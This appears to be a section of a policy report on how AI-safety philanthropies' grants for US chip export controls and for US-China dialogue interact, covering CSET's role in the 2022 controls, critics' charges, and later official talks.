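In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies building advanced AI might adopt, such as assessing risks before releasing a model and letting outsiders audit it. All but one of the practices had majority support. People in the field can therefore agree on a good deal of safety policy, so disputes over China needn't come from a general inability to agree.

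The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign-policy experts how they expected AI capabilities and governance to look by 2035, and found that they disagreed on almost everything. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. Respondents saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, though CFR called this a dim prospect. These are forecasts, so two respondents could agree on the odds of a deal and still disagree about whether a donor should fund work toward one.

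### Public disagreement about China

Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and later led it, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of export controls. She said that harming China was one of the few aims American policymakers shared, so they could support the controls without deciding what the policy should achieve or how to tell whether it was working.

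If she is right, people who support the same grant may disagree about its purpose. One supporter may want controls to weaken the Chinese armed forces, another to protect American companies' lead, and a third to gain time for safety research. All three could approve a project on chip smuggling. But if China offered to limit its AI development in return for chips, the third might accept and the first would probably refuse.

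Toner also distinguishes controls on chipmaking equipment from controls on chips. She thinks there was a sound strategic case for restricting the equipment, because without it China would struggle to build its own chip industry. In her view, the government carried out those restrictions poorly and then mistakenly shifted its attention to the chips themselves. Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and, in 2025, IST's project on enforcing chip controls. Toner did not mention that project, but her argument implies that some of the effort spent on controlling chips would do more good elsewhere.

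Part of the dispute is about whether competition over AI has a clear end. If the first developer to build an AI that can improve itself gains a permanent advantage, even a short delay to China could matter a great deal. Toner thinks a long competition without a clear end is also quite possible, and that it is risky to assume otherwise. She also sees little evidence that Chinese leaders expect artificial general intelligence soon. That weakens the case for racing them. It also weakens the case for immediate talks, because the two governments don't agree on what the problem is.

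People concerned with AI safety have had similar arguments online. In a debate over whether CSET was hawkish, one participant described a choice between quickly establishing dominance over China and trying to negotiate with it. He thought many people in the field favoured dominance, though he saw no consensus. His evidence was his own impression of a recent security forum in Las Vegas, where he said many people worried about existential risk had expressed very hawkish opinions.

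Another writer argued that chip controls make an agreement to pause AI less likely. On this view, China will never accept permanent second place, so any deal has to set the same limit for both countries. The controls antagonise Chinese leaders, and the better they work, the larger the lead the United States would have to give up. The writer tentatively suggested that nuclear treaties may have come only after the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American arsenal. But the writer accepted that controls make sense for someone confident that American AI will be safer.

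A third commentator doubted that an agreement would last even if both governments took the danger seriously. A state that believed a few months' lead could bring lasting dominance would be tempted to break the agreement, and its rival would expect that. A donor who accepts this argument would expect grants for talks to achieve little and would favor spending more on keeping ahead, while one who thinks inspectors could detect cheating in time has a reason to fund verification instead.

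These disputes persist partly because events haven't settled them. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that some of the movement's concerns may only be borne out in the future, which limits feedback on which strategies work. A health charity can count malaria cases after a grant, but a donor who funds chip controls to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether the controls helped.

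Campos and Schiff also report other scholars' criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", shaped by a small community with its own style of reasoning. This seems to be evidence against deep disagreement among donors and their advisers, though people with the same training and moral outlook can still disagree about how Beijing will respond to a chip ban. A shared culture may even help a funder tolerate such a disagreement, since each side can trust the other's motives.

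### How to tell disagreement from a hedge

Disagreement in the field is much better documented than disagreement within any one funder. Toner, Remler and Sheehan have published their views under their own names, but grantmakers rarely publish their objections to a colleague's proposal. A funder whose staff agree could still support people who disagree, either because it wants to hear both arguments or because it cares more about the quality of their research than their conclusions. Disputes among grantees therefore don't show that the funder's staff were divided.

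Individual valuations would be the best evidence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publish both their first and final inputs, as long as they respect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of other recommenders. If the recommenders who valued RAND highly put a low value on the Simon Institute, and vice versa, the mix would come from disagreement. If the same people valued both highly, they might instead be hedging or see no conflict between the two. Comparing the first and final inputs would also show whether discussion brought the two sides closer.

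A weaker test is whether the mix changes when the recommenders do, as it should if their opinions determine it. None of the three Main Track recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) appears among the four named for 2025. In 2025, leaving out matching pledges, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation received about 4.4 times as much through the fund as the Simon Institute. For the fund's other security and cooperation grants from 2022 to 2026, the ratio was about 1.4 to 1. But the panel did not change completely, since Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track both years. Both years' lists also leave out recommenders who chose to stay anonymous, and different organisations may have applied.

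In Coefficient Giving's reorganisation, Caleb Watney is taking over US policy from Muehlhauser, which may provide another test. If the balance of grants changes soon afterwards, with no new explanation or change in American policy, that would suggest the earlier mix partly reflected Muehlhauser's own judgement, because a hedge set by someone above both teams should continue after the handover. But growth in one team's budget could shift the balance too, so we would also need to know who set the budgets and why.

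A funder's response to a shortage of money would also help show whether the mix came from disagreement. If the funder backed both kinds of work as a deliberate hedge, it should protect the smaller side from cuts that would leave it useless. If the mix came from disagreement, each grantmaker would defend their own projects, and the result would depend on who had more influence.

A funder could also hedge by choosing advisers who disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did something similar by setting up separate panels for fairness and freedom, so that seeking consensus would not crowd out either value. If Tallinn had chosen his recommenders for their opposing views on China, he would have intended their disagreement. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists among his priorities speed limits on AI, certification of data centres, off-switches and controls built into hardware. Both an American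 regulator and an international inspector could use most of these, and none requires a recommender to take a side on China.

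## What do critics charge, and does one kind of grant undo the other?

Critics accuse these donors of taking a side on China, though they disagree about which one, even though paying for off-switches or data-centre certification may let a donor avoid doing so. Jacob Davis, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, accuses them of stoking hostility towards China, while James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative lobbying group, accuses them of wanting China to win. Both writers are attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose main funders include Moskovitz.

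### Which grantees each critic counts

Davis's Jacobin article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists "key players" in President Biden's October 2022 decision to restrict chip sales to China. Davis was more specific in a second Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024), writing that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, which he described as aligned with effective altruism and funded by Open Philanthropy.

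Erwin makes the opposite charge in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, which the Daily Caller News Foundation distributed. He bases it on domestic regulation, objecting to Senator Richard Blumenthal's proposal to license AI developers, which he attributes to a fellow in Blumenthal's office funded by effective altruists. He argues that such rules would delay American companies while Huawei and other Chinese firms pulled ahead.

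| | Davis | Erwin |
|---|---|---|
| Donor named | Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz |
| Grantees counted | CSET and its alumni in government | A Senate fellow and unnamed think tanks |
| Policy blamed | Chip export controls | Licensing, safety rules and "globalist governance agreements" |
| Grants that don't fit the charge | Carnegie Endowment, Safe AI Forum, the CNAS group with Chinese and Russian experts | CSET, RAND, CNAS, the IST project on export controls |

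Davis picked the better target in terms of money, because Open Philanthropy gave CSET about 46 times as much as it gave the Carnegie Endowment's governance research and the Safe AI Forum combined. Erwin says the movement has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on think tanks and fellows, but he names no think tank and never mentions chip export controls. If his total includes CSET and RAND, some of the spending he criticizes funded advice on keeping chips from China.

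His claim about fellows is better supported. Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But fellows can work for hawks as easily as for regulators.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers the general charge without naming Erwin. It estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power for AI as China. The safety bills it discusses would mostly make large companies publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. The post estimates that this would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

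Chip sales would make a much larger difference. The post cites projections by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington also allowed sales of a powerful chip then under discussion, the United States would add only about twice as much.

The 1% to 2% figure is a rough estimate for modest rules, based partly on conversations with people at AI companies. The author accepts that much stricter rules could cost far more. Still, the reply seriously weakens Erwin's case, because safety advocates have supported the policy that matters most to the American lead. The author also concedes much of Davis's case, writing of people worried about AI safety, "We actually want to win the race with China."

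One online commenter who disagreed with most of Davis's first article accepted that CSET had contributed substantially to the controls, but denied that the controls had wrecked global supply chains or failed to hold back Chinese AI. Others objected that Davis had counted Eric Schmidt as a longtermist on thin evidence. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so if he is not a longtermist, less of the commission's influence can be credited to the movement.

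### CSET and the October 2022 chip controls

The rules of 7 October 2022 stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American companies from selling their best AI chips to China and restricted sales of equipment for making such chips. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

The fullest account of the chip export controls' origins comes from The Wire China (2025), whose reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously. It supports much of what Davis says about personnel. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment going to China. By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, as had Matheny and other CSET alumni. They had instructions to start work on equipment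 controls as early as the presidential transition. Several former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy.

Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and Schmidt's commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject. Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that former CSET officials drove the administration's work on export controls and heavily influenced the thinking of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan.

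But the first Trump administration had already taken several steps that made the controls possible. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List. That hurt the company less than officials had promised, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. In 2020 officials turned to the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made anywhere with American technology. They also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to block exports of its most advanced chip-making machines to China.

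Chris McGuire, who led research at Schmidt's commission, said the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". The commission's 2021 report also recommended export controls on China, and McGuire then joined the Biden administration too. Congress had created the commission, so one of the two outside bodies that Allen singled out was not a philanthropic project, although Matheny had worked at both.

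Sullivan and Biden also supported the policy. Biden asked for narrow controls, but told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological and economic competition with China more generally. He had approved the controls by early 2022. After that, officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip, and negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. Then Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August, and China fired missiles into the waters around it. A former official said that this made steps already under way "all the more urgent".

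These dates weaken some of the links Davis draws. One is through Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official who joined CSET in February 2022 and later praised the controls before Congress. By the time he joined, Biden had approved the controls or was about to. Davis also sees CSET's influence in one rule's warning that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, but Pentagon officials could have written the same warning without reading a CSET report.

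CSET alumni clearly helped to make the policy, but Washington might well have restricted China's chip supply without them, given what the Trump administration had done and what Sullivan and Biden wanted. The think tank more likely affected the speed and reach of the controls. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra's group took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Industry analysts were surprised that the rules cut off AI chips altogether, the part of the policy that CSET's own Helen Toner later called a mistake.

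Even this estimate depends on officials' descriptions of their own work. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a Carnegie Endowment report (2026), warn that such interviewees may inflate their achievements.

Open Philanthropy's responsibility is even harder to establish. It funded CSET as an institution and did not choose its recommendations, and it intended the launch grant partly to temper Washington's focus on technological superiority. In September 2022 Sullivan announced that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in technologies such as semiconductors, and former CSET staff helped carry out that policy. On this account, the grant may have strengthened the focus it was meant to temper. Chivvis and Hsia would describe the policy more kindly, since they believe the administration wanted to keep American advantages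 while avoiding war and did not seek dominance.

### Who promoted the idea of a race

A security grant could also harm cooperation by persuading officials that the United States and China are in a race that only one can win. Transformer's article attributes that idea mainly to technology companies, based on a study its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. American fears of losing to China in AI took hold in 2017, when the Chinese government announced its aim to lead the world by 2030. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

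Palantir and Scale AI also used this argument to win large military contracts. Their heads warned about China while pressing for more use of AI in defence. More recently, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website with the warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

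*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and AI companies invoke national security to argue against domestic rules. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. The paper argues that the same rhetoric reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". If so, it would directly obstruct the work that cooperation grants support.

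Evidence from China only partly supports the story of an AI race. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West by people who often stand to benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes more cautiously that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The government's main AI plan does not mention AGI, according to Transformer, and officials have made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's computing power. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Their companies are competing with American ones, though they invest far less.

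Philanthropy also played a part in this. Transformer names CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, credited a RAND draft for his "entente strategy", under which allied democracies would advance quickly while denying rivals access to chips. Private money also kept the message of Schmidt's commission going after it closed. The AI Now Institute notes that the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project opened in October 2021, the same month the commission closed, with the same leaders and stated goals.

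But the story had already spread through technology and defence circles before Open Philanthropy launched CSET in 2019, so the donors did not start it. They were also never its richest promoters. One political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million, roughly what Open Philanthropy gave CSET over seven years.

Believing in an AI race doesn't commit an official to keeping export controls on chips either. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to restrict exports, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

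Jacobin has since shifted its criticism to the companies. Its *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) accuses Silicon Valley of using the threat from China to shield itself from attempts to limit its power. Davis could still be right about who designed the chip controls, but the newer article fits the evidence better on who spread the idea of a race.

Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so its account calls for some caution. The funding gives the outlet a reason to blame companies more than CSET or RAND, although it names both think tanks. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who says that policymakers who believe in a race to AGI work from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China. Sheehan is another Coefficient Giving grantee, so the donor accused of promoting the race also funds people who dispute it.

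### Whether security grants taint money for dialogue

Founders Pledge describes a more direct way for one grant to damage another. A donor's past security funding can make its policy grants inside China look like an influence operation. Founders Pledge argues that dialogues avoid some of the obstacles to such grants, but that others may remain. In a separate passage, it warns that people may see a dialogue itself as an influence operation. Together, these passages imply that a donor's grants for export controls could discredit its grants for talks, though Founders Pledge doesn't say so explicitly or give an example.

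It suggests that money for dialogues should ideally come from neutral countries, or from coalitions in which no single donor stands out. It also suggests that organisers ask the other side what it thinks of a problem instead of telling it what to do.

Two dialogues allow a rough check. The longest-running, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, has met twelve times since October 2019. According to a prize essay by Yaqi Li in China Focus, its funders are the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, neither of which is among the donors to security-oriented AI work described above. Founders Pledge, which also funds CNAS, has contributed too. On its own, this example would suggest that a dialogue lasts longer when most of its money comes from funders with no connection to Washington's security think tanks.

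The International Dialogues on AI Safety suggest that security grants don't necessarily undo cooperation grants. Most of the known money for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, came from donors who also support RAND. Yet the forum held sessions in Beijing in March 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, and a Chinese institute co-hosted the Shanghai session. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, took part. Security funding evidently didn't keep leading Chinese scientists away. It may have discouraged others, but that would be hard to know, because people seldom announce that they turned down an invitation.

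Funding dialogue can also arouse suspicion in Washington. A Reagan administration official called the organisers of the Pugwash conferences "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". In 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. A security think tank that shares a donor with such events could lose access to the officials it hopes to advise. Erwin's article doesn't name any such think tank, but it shows how easily a critic could make the connection.

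### Whether the controls stopped the talks

The chip controls worsened relations between the United States and China. China retaliated by restricting American access to critical minerals, and its delegates at the 2024 Geneva meeting on AI wanted the controls lifted. Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that American policy has blocked progress on an international regime for AI safety. If he is right, the grants that helped produce the controls worked against the grants for dialogue. This fits the version of the donor's model in which security work makes a deal less likely.

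Meetings nevertheless became more frequent in some channels. All five sessions of the International Dialogues on AI Safety took place after October 2022. At the Beijing session, scientists from both countries named five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including self-replication without human approval. Brookings and Tsinghua published their glossary of AI terms in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Private donors' contribution is easiest to establish here, because they paid for the meetings and governments probably would not have.

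Official contact did not closely track the timing of the controls. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, and Biden and Xi met in California the next month. Military contacts that had broken down during the pandemic resumed in 2024. Chivvis and Hsia attribute China's earlier reluctance to American forces near its coast, a belief that crisis hotlines would embolden Washington, and perhaps officers' fear of looking weak. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the Chinese balloon over the United States in early 2023 caused further delays. Chivvis and Hsia do not list chips among the reasons in their account of the military talks.

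The controls may therefore have affected what the two sides could agree on more than whether they met. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe the talks that would have taken place without the controls.

#### The November 2024 statement

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chivvis and Hsia call this a modest victory for strategic stability. The agreement's practical value is uncertain, partly because it binds only two of the nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect the same limit, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. The agreement also didn't slow the chip restrictions, which the Commerce Department tightened again in December.

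In 2021, Carnegie Corporation of New York began funding CNAS talks in which experts worked on this same subject. The match in subject is close, but it is weaker evidence of influence than there is for CSET's part in the chip controls. Reporters have named the CSET alumni who worked on those controls inside the White House, while nothing comparable connects a member of the CNAS group to the text agreed in Lima.

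Unofficial talks could plausibly help official efforts. A former official who took part in talks on AI and biology funded by Founders Pledge said that he and another participant could tell their old colleagues about the discussions "over a beer". Founders Pledge also cites a study of conflict mediation, which found that official efforts were about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial ones accompanied them, but treats the figure as weak evidence because unofficial talks may be more common in conflicts that are easier to settle.

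Li's essay in China Focus is more pessimistic. Li writes that there is no mechanism for bringing the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions into American technical standards, and that the researchers who attend dialogues and the security think tanks that advise Congress move in different professional circles. Li also says that different donors support the two groups, but according to the grant records, Open Philanthropy funded both. A donor that funds both could introduce its grantees to one another, which would help the dialogues more than balancing the amounts it gives each group.

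#### The official dialogue of 2026

By the spring of 2026, the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and in September they announced a dialogue. In November, the same week as the Commerce Department's chip rule, Trump and Xi still agreed, according to Bessent, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. It is still unknown whether the rule will make the dialogue less productive.

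The agreement resembles what Stokes and Remler urged in May at CNAS, which Coefficient Giving and Carnegie Corporation of New York both fund. The two presidents also had their own reasons to want such an agreement, and Biden had left them a text to build on. If anyone carried the idea from a privately funded meeting or paper into the negotiations, their name is not yet public.
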